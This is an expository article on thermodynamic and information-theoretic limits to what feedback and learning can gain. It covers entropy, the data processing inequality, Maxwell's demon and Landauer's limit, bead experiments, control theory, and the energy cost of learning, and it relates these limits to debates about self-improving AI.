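# Thermodynamic and information-theoretic limits on what learning systems can gain from feedback

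## What do entropy, information and feedback mean here?

Feedback is a signal about the result of a system's behaviour that changes how the system behaves later. Thermostats use feedback, and so does most machine learning, where a program adjusts itself after each score. Physicists have long studied how much a system can gain from feedback. Computer scientists took up the question more recently, using closely related mathematics.

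An AI system that learns from feedback, and gets better at learning as it goes, seems able to improve without end. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) traces this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to outthink any human could design an even better machine. Some critics reply that physics rules out endless improvement, and others that information theory does.

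### One turn of the loop

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. When asked for 17 × 24, it picks one token after another until it reaches an answer. Suppose it makes eight attempts, called rollouts, and two end in the correct answer, 408. A checking program compares each final number with a stored answer and returns 1 for those two and 0 for the other six. A training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, to make the choices in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. After this update, perhaps three in eight attempts would succeed.

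The model acts, receives a signal and updates. A physicist follows much the same steps when measuring which half of a box a particle is in and then moving a wall accordingly.

The checking program is a verifier, meaning that it judges an output by a standard independent of the model's own assessment. If the model instead writes the questions, answers them and grades the answers itself, the system is a self-contained loop. Much of the argument about AI depends on the difference between these two arrangements.

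### Three quantities, with coins

The Shannon entropy of a random variable X is the average uncertainty about it. In bits,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. Cover, in *Which Processes Satisfy the Second Law?*, reads the number as the fewest yes-no questions, on average, that will settle the outcome. For one toss of the biased coin that still means one question, of course. The saving comes with long runs, where a single question ("were all ten heads?") can often dispose of many tosses at once. Entropy is largest when all outcomes are equally likely, and for m outcomes the maximum is log₂ m.

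Physical entropy is the thermodynamic quantity, measured in joules per kelvin. It is proportional to Shannon entropy when the random variable is the microscopic state of a piece of matter. One bit then corresponds to k ln 2, or about 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The conversion makes no sense for other random variables. For example, a language model's distribution over its next outputs has a Shannon entropy, called the policy entropy. This can fall to nearly zero as probability concentrates on one output, while the chips running the model stay as hot as before.

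Mutual information measures what one variable reveals about another. Write H(X|Y) for the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Then

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Say a friend looks at a fair coin and calls out the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Before the call, there is 1 bit of uncertainty. Afterward, the odds are nine to one that the call is right, which leaves 0.469 bits, so the call carried 0.531 bits of information about the coin. If the friend called heads or tails at random, the call would carry 0 bits.

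The last of the three, relative entropy or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

Relative entropy, D(P||Q), is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. In Cover's interpretation, the shortest possible code for Q uses about D(P||Q) extra bits per outcome when the outcomes actually follow P. If P is the nine-in-ten coin and Q the fair one, the excess is 0.531 bits. Swapping them makes it 0.737 bits, so relative entropy is not a distance in the everyday sense, which would be the same in both directions.

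The figure 0.531 has appeared twice because mutual information and relative entropy are related. Sagawa (2020), in *Entropy, Divergence, and Majorization in Classical and Quantum Thermodynamics*, writes mutual information as the relative entropy between the actual joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent. For the coin and the friend, the four combinations have probabilities 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, against 0.25 each under independence, which again gives 0.531. When Q is uniform over m outcomes, D(P||Q) equals log₂ m − H(P), which for the biased coin is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531.

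### The data processing inequality

Suppose the friend passes the call to a second person, who never sees the coin and repeats what they heard. Coin, call and repetition form a chain X → Y → Z, meaning that Z depends on X only through Y. The data processing inequality is the theorem that in any such chain

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

MIT's *Convexity and related notions*, a lecture from a 2010 course on information theory, proves it in a few lines. The chain rule for mutual information splits what Y and Z jointly reveal about X into what one reveals alone plus what the other then adds. The split works in either order, and the total is the same both ways:

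I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

Here I(X;Y|Z) is the information Y adds about X when Z is already known. Because Z depends on X only through Y, it adds nothing about X once Y is known, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero. That leaves I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). The last term cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). The two are equal exactly when the last term is zero, meaning that Z keeps all the information Y has about X.

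If the second person also errs one time in ten, their report matches the coin with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the information about the coin drops from 0.531 bits to 0.320. A third person with the same error rate reduces it to 0.198 bits, and no processing of the final report can recover the lost information.

The theorem has no exceptions, but it applies only to such chains. If the second person looks at the coin, Z depends on X directly as well as through Y, so I(X;Z|Y) is no longer zero and the proof fails. Rolling dice instead would add no information about the coin. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026), which applies the inequality to training language models, points out that internal randomness can change what a system explores but adds no information about X unless it is correlated with X. The inequality limits only information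 about X, so if the second person adds random muttering, the repetition can have more entropy than the call and still carry less information about the coin.

### The common root with the second law

According to the second law of thermodynamics, the physical entropy of an isolated system does not fall on average. Merhav (2010) showed in *Data Processing Theorems and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* that the data processing inequality and the form of the second law that applies to random processes are special cases of one principle. In its simplest version, the principle is that the relative entropy between two probability distributions cannot grow when both pass through the same random process. Similarly, blurring two photographs in the same way does not make them easier to tell apart.

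Cover's proof uses the same method as before. Let P and Q be two distributions over a system's current state, and P′ and Q′ the distributions one step later. The relative entropy between the two joint distributions of current and next state can be split in either order. Splitting off the current state first gives D(P||Q) plus a term for the difference between the transition rules, which is zero because both distributions follow the same process. Splitting off the next state first gives D(P′||Q′) plus a term that cannot be negative. So D(P||Q) ≥ D(P′||Q′).

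The data processing inequality follows when P is the joint distribution of X and Y, Q is the version in which they are independent, and the process turns Y into Z while leaving X alone. The relative entropy is I(X;Y) before the process and I(X;Z) after it, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y). The second law follows when Q is the stationary distribution, which the process leaves unchanged. P then cannot move further from Q in relative entropy. If Q is uniform over m states, D(P||Q) is log₂ m − H(P), so the Shannon entropy H(P) cannot fall.

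Merhav's full theorem also covers quantities that replace the negative logarithm in relative entropy with any other convex function (one whose graph bends upwards). These quantities cannot grow either, and some of them give tighter limits than the usual one, so a limit in bits can be correct but loose. In one of Merhav's examples, a sender transmits letters one at a time from an alphabet 1.5 times the size of the channel's. The only error allowed is mistaking a letter for the next one, and the received letters must be equally frequent. The ordinary inequality puts the error rate at no less than about 14%, while Merhav's variant raises that minimum to about 21%.

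Cover proves that entropy rises from every starting point only when the stationary distribution is uniform. Suppose a machine resets a coin every second, to heads with probability 0.9, whatever it showed before. If the coin starts as a fair toss, its entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.469 bits after one second, while its relative entropy to the stationary distribution falls from 0.737 bits to zero, as it must. Similarly, a cup of tea loses entropy as it cools, while the room gains more than the tea loses.

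So the second law needs physics that the data processing inequality does not. For an isolated system, the extra ingredient is the postulate of statistical physics that all accessible states of the same energy are equally likely in equilibrium, which makes the stationary distribution uniform. For a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T, Sagawa assumes instead that the process leaves the Gibbs distribution unchanged. This is the thermal equilibrium distribution, in which a state of energy E has a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT). Put it in the place of Q, use natural logarithms, and the rule that relative entropy cannot grow becomes

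ΔS ≥ Q_heat/(kT),

where ΔS is the change in the system's Shannon entropy and Q_heat is the average heat it absorbs. This is the Clausius inequality of the textbooks, and the Landauer limit on the cost of erasing a bit is a short step from it.

That line depends on several further assumptions. The system's energy levels stay fixed during the step, so any change in its energy counts as heat rather than work. The surroundings stay close to equilibrium, so the heat they receive can be treated as an increase in their entropy. Finally, each step depends on the past only through the current state, which is called the Markov property. Cover calls this "a strong assumption" and warns that the property can be lost when microscopic states are grouped into coarser ones, as they are in any practical description.

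Under conditions like these, relative entropy corresponds to an amount of wasted work. Merhav (2009), in *Physics of the Shannon Limits*, considers a system in equilibrium whose energy levels are changed abruptly. The average work this takes exceeds the minimum by kT times D(P||Q), measured in nats, where P is the old equilibrium distribution and Q the new one. If a particle sits on the left with probability 0.9 and both sides are suddenly made equally favourable, the wasted work at room temperature is about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

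That earlier paper also suggests that the limits of information theory conceptually come from physics, especially the second law, and that the reverse may be true. The common-root account seems safer, because the proof of the data processing inequality uses no physics and would hold in a universe without the second law. Neither the inequality nor the second law can therefore replace the other. A computer can obey the second law, giving off heat, while it learns a great deal about some X from new observations. A chain of messages can also lose information about X without noticeable energy use.

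### Information in a single object

Entropy is a property of a distribution, so it isn't defined for a single string of symbols. Kolmogorov complexity is. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print x and stop. A sequence of a million alternating heads and tails has a tiny complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A sequence of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to its full length, since fewer than one such sequence in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) give the standard cautions that K(x) is defined only up to an additive constant, which depends on the choice of computer, and that no program can compute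 it exactly for every x. Cover notes that for long outputs of a well-behaved random source, the complexity per symbol approaches the source's entropy per symbol. Leonid Levin proved analogues of the data processing inequality for algorithmic information.

### Energy, information and closed loops

Arguments that feedback must run out come in different kinds, and writers on AI do not always keep them apart.

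Some limits are about energy. They are derived from the second law of thermodynamics and expressed in joules, or in operations per second for a given power supply. Supplying more power raises a limit on the rate of operations. For instance, *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) derives a limit in nats per second (a nat is about 1.44 bits) from the maximum power a computing site can draw, its lowest operating temperature, and the efficiency of its equipment and cooling.

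Spending more energy does not raise a limit on information. If Y holds 0.531 bits about the coin, no amount of energy spent processing Y will yield 0.6, and the learner can get more only by observing the coin again. The limit depends on what the learner has observed and on what X is, so claims about "the information in the training data" mean little until someone specifies what the information is about.

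Limits on loops that train models on their own output are narrower still, because they apply to a particular way of training. Zenil and colleagues argue that a model trained only to reproduce its predecessor's distribution will match that distribution if training works perfectly, and that any drift caused by sampling error may be useful, neutral or harmful. They conclude that "closed-loop distribution matching is not itself an improvement operator", a thesis they describe as narrower than a universal impossibility theorem. The thesis doesn't depend on whether humans take part. An automated laboratory that runs experiments and reads its own instruments may need no people, but its loop is still open to the world, as is the loop of the model that multiplies 17 by 24 and gets feedback from a checker.

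How high any of these limits is matters as much as whether it exists. Ord doubts that anyone who models explosive growth in AI expects a real quantity to reach infinity, and thinks the curve would probably level off somewhere. Early results cannot show where. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, cautions that gains over a few generations of systems do not imply sustained acceleration. But a ceiling can also be so high that its effect is hard to notice. In the standard equation for growth that levels off, which Ord gives as an example, a ceiling at a million times the starting level slows growth by only 1% once the quantity has grown ten-thousandfold.

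## How much can measurement and feedback reduce a physical system's entropy?

In 1871 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described a being that seemed able to violate the second law of thermodynamics using only measurement and feedback. The being, now called Maxwell's demon, controls a tiny trapdoor between two chambers of gas at the same temperature. It measures the molecules and opens the door at the right moments, so that fast ones collect on one side and slow ones on the other. This lowers the gas's physical entropy. One chamber warms and the other cools, and an engine running on the temperature difference can do useful work.

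### Szilard's one-molecule engine

In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in a box. The box sits in a heat bath, meaning surroundings so large that their temperature T stays the same whatever heat they give or take. Bennett, in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, analyses a version of the engine that works roughly like this:

1. The demon slides a thin wall into the middle of the box. The molecule is now in the left or the right half, with equal probability.
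2. The demon measures which half, and so gains one bit.
3. The demon attaches a weight to the wall by a pulley, on the side that lets the molecule lift it. The molecule keeps bouncing off the wall and slowly pushes it to the far end of the empty half.
4. The demon removes the wall and the pulley. The molecule has the whole box again, as it did at the start.

A gas of one molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V. Adding up pressure times change in volume, from half the box to the whole box, gives the work:

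W = kT ln 2,

or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. The molecule's own average energy doesn't change, because its temperature doesn't, so all of this work comes out of the bath as heat. A demon that skipped the measurement would have to guess where to attach the weight, and on average it would gain nothing.

Moving the wall away from the center lowers the average work. Suppose the demon inserts it so that the left part takes up a tenth of the box. One time in ten the molecule is in that part, and expanding from there yields kT ln 10, or 2.3 kT. The other nine times, the expansion yields 0.105 kT. The average is 0.325 kT, less than half the yield with a central wall. For any wall position, the average work is kT times the Shannon entropy of the measurement result in nats, which is at most ln 2 (one bit) because the result has two possible values. *Information Thermodynamics* (2011) compares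 the engine's role to that of the Carnot cycle, whose efficiency no real heat engine can exceed.

### Landauer's limit and Bennett's answer

At the end of the cycle the gas is back in its initial state, but the demon's memory still holds a record, "left" or "right". The demon has to clear this record before it can use the same memory again.

In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that clearing a memory must increase the entropy of its surroundings. A memory that holds 0 or 1 with equal probability has a physical entropy of k ln 2, and a memory that certainly holds 0 has none, so resetting the memory to 0 removes k ln 2 of entropy from it. The laws of motion never take two different states of a closed system to the same state, so the distinction between the memory's two possible initial states must persist in the surroundings. The entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2, and if it rises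 through heating, the heat is at least kT ln 2. This minimum heat, called the Landauer limit, equals the work that the demon gained.

Bennett used the limit to explain why the demon can't violate the second law. Earlier physicists had mostly attributed this to the measurement. Léon Brillouin, for instance, pointed out that a demon needs light to see a molecule, and that it takes energy to make light that stands out against the glow of the warm surroundings. Bennett replied that measurement need not dissipate any energy in principle. Copying a bit into a blank memory is logically reversible, because anyone who has both the original and the copy can undo it. Dissipation is unavoidable only in a step that sends two different states to the same state, as clearing the record does. Bennett reads Szilard's paper as ambiguous, because in most of it the entropy increase seems to come from the measurement,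 but in the detailed mathematics at the end it comes from the resetting.

The demon cannot clear its memory at the end of the cycle by reversibly subtracting the molecule's position from the record, because by then the molecule can be anywhere in the box and the record no longer indicates where it is. The philosophers John Earman and John Norton suggested having the demon run one program if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right. Each program is written for a known memory state, so it can reset the memory without erasing anything unknown. Bennett replied that both programs must end by returning to the first step of the cycle, where two histories merge into one and the demon dissipates kT ln 2 instead of during erasure.

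Some or all of the work may go into measurement rather than erasure. According to *Bounds in Nonequilibrium Quantum Dynamics* (2022), measuring and erasing together require at least the work value of the information. The title of *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) shows that the older view still has defenders, but the total matters more here than how it is divided between the two steps. Ehrich and Sivak (2023), in *Energy and information flows in autonomous systems*, summarize the mainstream position that acquiring, processing and storing information takes at least as much work as anyone can gain from it.

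### A second law that includes feedback

Szilard's engine is one machine with one perfect measurement. Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, found the limit for any system in contact with a heat bath and for measurements with errors:

W ≤ −ΔF + kT × I.

W is the average work extracted. F is the system's free energy (its energy minus temperature times physical entropy), and −ΔF is the decrease in F. Without feedback, this decrease is the most work anyone can extract at constant temperature. I is the mutual information, in nats, between the system and the measurement result.

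In the classical version of the proof, learning the measurement result lowers the Shannon entropy of the system and bath by I on average. The controller then performs an operation that depends on the result. For each result, the system and bath together evolve reversibly, so their entropy stays the same. To someone who doesn't know the result, the final state is a mixture of the states for each result, and a mixture has at least as much entropy as its parts have on average. So the total entropy cannot fall by more than I. The step from entropy to work uses the fact that the relative entropy between the final state and thermal equilibrium cannot be negative.

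If the demon's detector is wrong one time in ten, each measurement provides 0.531 bits (0.368 nats) of information. Because the box's free energy is the same at the start and end of the cycle, the demon can extract at most 0.531 kT ln 2 of work per cycle on average, about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K.

A demon can reach this figure, but only if it allows for its own errors. If it pushed the wall all the way to one end, as Szilard's does, then one time in ten it would be squeezing the molecule into no space at all, which would take unlimited work. Suppose instead that it stops the wall when the side that it believes to be occupied fills a fraction f of the box. The average work, in units of kT, is

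0.9 ln(2f) + 0.1 ln(2(1 − f)).

The yield is largest at f = 0.9, where it equals the limit of 0.368 exactly. It falls to 0.22 at f = 0.99 and is almost zero at f = 0.999. The best stopping point therefore matches the detector's reliability, and a demon that overestimates that reliability can lose all of the gain from the measurement.

With two heat baths, the same inequality allows feedback to exceed Carnot efficiency. For a given amount of heat from the hot bath, one bit adds at most kT ln 2 of work, where T is the temperature of the cold bath. This does not violate the second law, because the inequality excludes the work needed to run the controller.

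*The Second Law of Thermodynamics and Quantum Feedback Control* (Jacobs, 2009) showed that a controller can reach the limit whatever measurement it makes. But *Quantum and Information Thermodynamics* (2016) notes that even the classical version of the limit requires conditions on the measurement that authors seldom state, and quantum systems need a different measure of information. Other versions cover systems that exchange information continuously. In one of these, *Learning rate matrix and information-thermodynamic trade-off relation* (Matsumoto, Sasa and Dechant, 2025) found that a subsystem needs some flow of information to appear to break the second law, but that a very large flow generally increases the dissipation.

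### Two experiments with microscopic beads

Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010) built the first working engine of Szilard's type, described in *Information heat engine*. They pinned a pair of joined polystyrene beads, each 287 nanometres across, to a glass surface so that the pair could only rotate. Electric fields gave the pair an energy landscape like a spiral staircase, with barriers of about 3 kT between the steps. Collisions with the surrounding water made it jump between steps at random, more often down than up.

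A camera recorded the pair's angle every 44 milliseconds. A computer switched the field only if the pair had moved into a chosen region. The new landscape had its peaks and valleys swapped, which tended to trap the pair one step higher. The pair climbed the stairs when the delay between measuring and switching was shortest, at 1.1 milliseconds. With long delays it slid down, because the measurement was out of date by the time the field switched.

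At the shortest delay, the pair was in the chosen region in 5.9% of the measurements, so each measurement provided 0.22 nats of information. In each cycle the pair gained on average 0.062 kT more free energy than the work done on it, which means the engine turned 28% of its information into energy. Toyabe and colleagues point out that the demon consisted of ordinary laboratory computers, so a large machine had to use energy for the microscopic one to gain it. Later engines were much more efficient. In *Lossless Brownian information engine* (2018), a trapped particle converted 98.5 ± 1.1% of the available information into energy.

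The other experiment tested how much energy it takes to erase a bit. The group first published the result in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives the full account. The memory was a glass bead 2 micrometres across, held in water by a laser that switched quickly between two positions about a micrometre apart. This created two wells where the bead could sit, with left standing for 0 and right for 1. To erase the bit, the researchers lowered the barrier between the wells from over 8 kT to about 2.2 kT, moved the whole water cell so that the water's drag pushed the bead into the left well, and then raised the barrier again. Half of the runs began in each well, and the procedure was the same for both.

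Fast erasures released much more heat than the limit, and slow ones came close to it. The average heat followed a curve of the form A + B/τ, where τ is how long the force acted, in seconds. The best fit gave A = 0.72 kT, compared with the Landauer limit of 0.693 kT, and each average had an error of about 0.15 kT. The limit applies only to averages, so individual runs could release less heat than the limit and often did. In some runs, the bead absorbed heat.

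The result is slightly weaker because the researchers averaged only the runs in which the bead ended up in the correct well, and estimated the heat from moving the barrier by simulation instead of measuring it. The limit is also lower when erasure sometimes fails. If it succeeds with probability p, the limit is kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]. In the slowest runs, which took 40 seconds, about 80% succeeded, so the limit was 0.19 kT. The average heat over all of those runs was 0.26 kT. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) describes an earlier test with optical tweezers as one of partial erasure, and uses a different kind of trap, in which a computer simulates the wells by constantly nudging the particle.

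### Norton's objections

Norton has argued for more than 20 years that researchers in this area promise too much. Most recently, in *Too Good to Be True*, Norton (2026) calls their successes "merely tendentious relabeling of mundane thermodynamics".

Part of the case is a dilemma that Norton and Earman set out in the 1990s. If the demon is a physical system that obeys the second law, then it cannot break that law, and information adds nothing to the explanation. If it need not obey the second law, then information theory must supply a new principle to stop it, and nobody has given independent grounds for one. Bennett concedes much of this and calls Landauer's principle in a sense a restatement of the second law. He values it for showing where dissipation is unavoidable and for correcting the belief that every measurement or copying step must dissipate about kT.

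Norton thinks this belief is correct. At the scale of molecules, random thermal motion is as likely to undo a step as to complete it unless the step creates entropy. According to *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin' …"* (Myrvold and Norton, 2023), a step must create at least k ln r of entropy to be r times as likely to stay completed as to be reversed. This minimum applies to every step, including logically reversible ones. Odds of 20 to 1 require about 3k, more than four times the k ln 2 in Landauer's limit. At those odds, the four steps of Szilard's cycle would create about 12k of entropy to obtain 0.69 kT of work. Norton thinks the reversible measuring devices that Bennett proposed would shake too violently to measure anything.

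Another objection is that Shannon entropy is not always linked to heat. Norton argues that the link holds for a gas molecule with a probability of one half of being on the left, because the molecule really does move back and forth. He argues that it fails in general for a stored bit, which stays where it is, so that the probability describes only what someone knows about it. Take a memory with two equal wells that contains a 0 with probability 0.9. Its Shannon entropy is 0.469 bits, but Norton calculates that erasing it creates k ln 2 of entropy whatever the probability, because lowering the barrier lets the particle move through both wells. This is closer to Bennett's view than it sounds. Bennett also says that erasing a known bit heats the surroundings, but treats the heat as waste that a better-designed procedure could avoid. In *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (2025),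 Norton applies the minimum dissipation only to erasure that leaves the surroundings in the same state whatever the bit was.

Several philosophers and physicists have defended Landauer's principle. Ladyman and Robertson (2013), in *Landauer Defended*, upheld a proof that a machine able to erase information while dissipating less heat than Landauer's limit could be used to violate the second law. Norton (2013), in *Author's Reply to Landauer Defended*, answered that the proof's rules already allow processes that violate the second law. In a letter to the journal Inference (2019), Andrew Jordan and Sreenath Manikandan wrote that they find the principle easy to derive and consistent with the experiments.

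Wayne Myrvold then produced a proof that does not assume ideal, reversible processes exist. Myrvold and Norton wrote together that this proof does not refute Norton, although some readers took it that way. Myrvold counts only the entropy created inside the memory, while Norton also counts the entropy created by the equipment that moves the barriers and walls. Both results can therefore be true, with the total entropy created higher than Landauer's limit. The glass bead experiment fits this reading, since it measured the heat the bead released and not the energy used by the laser or the moving stage.

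The dispute matters less to the question of what feedback can gain than its tone suggests. Norton also holds that a demon is impossible, and derives this directly from mechanics without mentioning information. If Norton is right, processing information dissipates more energy than Landauer's limit, but this would not imply that one bit can yield more than kT ln 2 of work. The same question of how much energy is dissipated arises when the system receiving the information is a learner with adjustable weights.

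### Control without heat

Engineers who use feedback usually want to hold a system steady, not to extract work from it. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, found a limit for this purpose that involves no temperature. They distinguish open-loop control, in which the controller acts without looking at the system, from closed-loop control, in which it looks first. Let X be the state of the system and C the state of the controller. Then

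ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

The left side is the reduction in the system's Shannon entropy with feedback, and ΔH_open is the greatest reduction possible without feedback. Each bit the controller gathers can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

The proof uses the fact that once the controller has measured the system and chosen an action c, it behaves like an open-loop controller facing a narrower range of possible states. On average, measurement has already reduced the uncertainty from H(X) to H(X) − I(X;C), and the action can remove at most ΔH_open more. The final uncertainty is therefore at least H(X) − I(X;C) − ΔH_open for someone who knows which action the controller chose, and no smaller for someone who doesn't.

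In the simplest example, the system is one bit, and the controller can flip it or leave it alone. If the controller doesn't read the bit, neither action makes it more predictable. A controller that reads the bit can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the result is always 0. This removes exactly as much uncertainty as the controller gained in information. A chaotic system is harder to control because small uncertainties grow. If the uncertainty doubles at each step whichever action the controller takes, the controller must gather at least one bit per step to stop the growth. The theorem covers a single round of measuring and acting, but *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) points to similar results for repeated rounds.

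*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, by Touchette and Lloyd, defines ΔH_open as the best entropy reduction over all possible starting distributions, not just the actual one. The two values can differ hugely, as a puzzle about locks shows.

### Selection, amplifiers and locks

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had made a similar claim in the 1950s. His law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), concerns a regulator that tries to keep an outcome constant despite disturbances. Suppose there are eight possible disturbances and the regulator has only two responses. If, for any given response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, at least four outcomes remain possible. In bits, the disturbances have a variety of three, the responses can remove at most one, and at least two remain. Ashby applied the same reasoning to choice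 in general: picking the right option more often than chance requires information about which option is right.

In "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", also from 1956, Ashby argued that this law does not prevent people from building a machine cleverer than its designer. Solving a problem means selecting an answer from many candidates. The designer needs to supply only a test for a good answer, and the machine can then generate candidates at random and stop at the first one that passes. The law rules out getting selection from nothing, just as the conservation of energy rules out getting power from nothing, but an amplifier can draw on another source.

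The information here comes from running the test, which the designer may have specified in a single line. If one candidate in a million is good, finding it takes about 20 bits of selection. Each test almost always fails, so its result provides only about 0.00002 bits, but the machine needs a million tests on average. Together they provide about 21 bits, which is just enough.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked in 2023 how much one bit of observation can add to a system's power to steer the world. Wentworth's measure of this power works like a communication channel. The system is given a randomly chosen goal, and its steering power is the number of bits an onlooker could learn about that goal from the outcome. In a simple case, the outcome is 0 if the system's action matches a hidden random bit and 1 if it doesn't. Seeing the hidden bit raises the system's steering power from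 zero to one bit. Wentworth conjectured that, in general, n bits of observation never add more than n bits of steering power.

The conjecture is false. One counterexample is a device that accepts a million-bit message and a 50-bit password. If the password is right, the message becomes the outcome, and otherwise the outcome is all zeros. A system that has seen the password can transmit the full million bits, while one that has to guess it can transmit only about a billionth of a bit on average. With a one-bit password, guessing works half the time and gives about 500,000 bits, so observing that single bit adds another 500,000. A longer message can make this gain as large as one likes, so dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, gives the answer as "arbitrarily many".

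This does not contradict Touchette and Lloyd. Suppose the right password wipes a million random bits from a disk. For someone who has to guess, the expected reduction in entropy is again about a billionth of a bit. But ΔH_open is a million bits, because in one possible starting distribution the password equals the guess, and acting blindly erases all million bits. The theorem's upper limit is then a million and fifty bits, which is correct but gives little indication of how much knowing the password helps.

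This doesn't contradict Sagawa and Ueda either. If the password unlocks a charged battery instead, the work comes from the fall in the battery's free energy, −ΔF, and the second law would have allowed someone to extract it without knowing the password. The information term still adds no more than kT ln 2 per bit. Knowledge of natural laws can work in much the same way as a password, so the point applies beyond artificial locks that somebody had to build and batteries that somebody had to charge. The name of the catalyst that turns nitrogen and hydrogen into ammonia takes only a few bits to write down, and a chemical plant can use that knowledge for every tonne of fertiliser it makes, as long as someone keeps supplying the gases and the energy.

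## What is the minimum energy cost of learning?

Szilard's demon clears its memory after every cycle, so it performs no better after a thousand cycles than after one. A learner keeps some of the information it gains, in weights that become correlated with something in the world. Building that correlation requires a minimum amount of energy, though the learner need not dissipate all of it as heat.

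### A neuron with jittering weights

Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, calculated this cost for a single artificial neuron. The neuron receives N inputs, each +1 or −1, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Its output is likely to be +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The weights are physical quantities in contact with a heat bath, so they jitter at random, like the glass bead in the erasure experiment. A spring-like force pulls each weight back towards zero, and the learning algorithm adds another force that depends on the examples.

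In this version, the neuron only had to memorise randomly assigned labels for a fixed set of inputs, so there was no rule to discover. In *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks*, Goldt and Seifert (2017) then added a teacher, a second neuron with random but fixed weights that labels random inputs without error. The first neuron, the student, receives the inputs and labels but not the teacher's weights, and must then label new inputs.

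The measure of learning is the mutual information between the teacher's label and the student's label on a new input. A student that is wrong one time in ten has 0.531 bits (0.368 nats), like the friend who calls out the coin. Goldt and Seifert proved that

I(true label; student's label) ≤ ΔS + Q/(kT).

Here ΔS is the change in the Shannon entropy of a single weight, in nats, and Q is the average heat the weight releases. The right side is the weight's entropy production in units of k. The efficiency of learning, η, is the left side divided by the right, so it can't exceed 1.

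ΔS is the change in uncertainty about the weight for someone who doesn't know the teacher. Before learning, the weight fluctuates around zero. Afterward, it fluctuates around a positive value for some teachers and a negative value for others, so that person's uncertainty increases.

A student with one weight only has to learn whether the teacher's weight is positive or negative, which is one bit, or 0.693 nats. Goldt and Seifert tried Hebbian learning, a rule from neuroscience that pushes a weight up when input and label agree and down when they differ. Suppose the push moves the average weight to three times the size of its typical jitter. The student is then wrong about one time in 740 and has learned 0.683 nats. If the push starts abruptly, the weight releases 4.5 kT of heat as it moves to its new position, and its entropy rises by 0.69 nats, so the efficiency is only 13%. If the push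 builds up over 100 times as long as the weight takes to settle, the heat falls to 0.09 kT and the efficiency rises to 88%.

A weaker push wastes less heat, but the student learns less from it. A push a third as strong, applied abruptly, releases 0.5 kT of heat and leaves the student wrong 16% of the time, for an efficiency of 31%. The efficiency approaches 1 only when the push is both very strong and very slow. In that limit the student learns the whole bit and releases no heat. The cost is then entirely ΔS, the one bit of memory that the weight has used up.

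### The proof and its assumptions

When a system gains information about something else, the second law requires its entropy change plus Q/(kT) to be at least as large as the information gained. Goldt and Seifert add up this requirement over all the student's weights, which shows that the total entropy change plus Q/(kT) must be at least the information the weights together carry about the teacher. Because the teacher's weights are independent of one another and the student's weights are statistically alike, the sum for each student weight must on average be at least the information that weight carries about its counterpart in the teacher. The student's answers depend on the teacher only through the student's weights, so by the data processing inequality, the answers can't carry more information about the teacher than the weights do.

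The proof needs several assumptions:

- Each weight has its own independent source of noise, and the noise and friction come from one heat bath at a fixed temperature.
- The student's weights start in equilibrium, independent of each other and of the teacher.
- The teacher never changes, and the inputs are random strings of +1 and −1.
- The network has either one weight or so many that the random contributions of single inputs average out to a bell curve.

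The inequality includes only the heat that the weights release. It excludes the teacher, the supply of examples, and the machinery that calculates and applies each push. Norton's objection to leaving out the equipment would apply here too.

Some of the 2016 proof's assumptions turned out to be unnecessary, including its exclusion of algorithms that use the neuron's own answers. Goldt's doctoral thesis, also titled *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning* (2018), extended the inequality to networks with many layers, learning without labels, teachers that change over time, and algorithms that use the network's answers. These algorithms include backpropagation, the standard method of working out how each weight contributed to an error. The thesis also showed that, at a fixed rate of dissipation, a system can learn faster only by learning less reliably.

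### What happens in large networks

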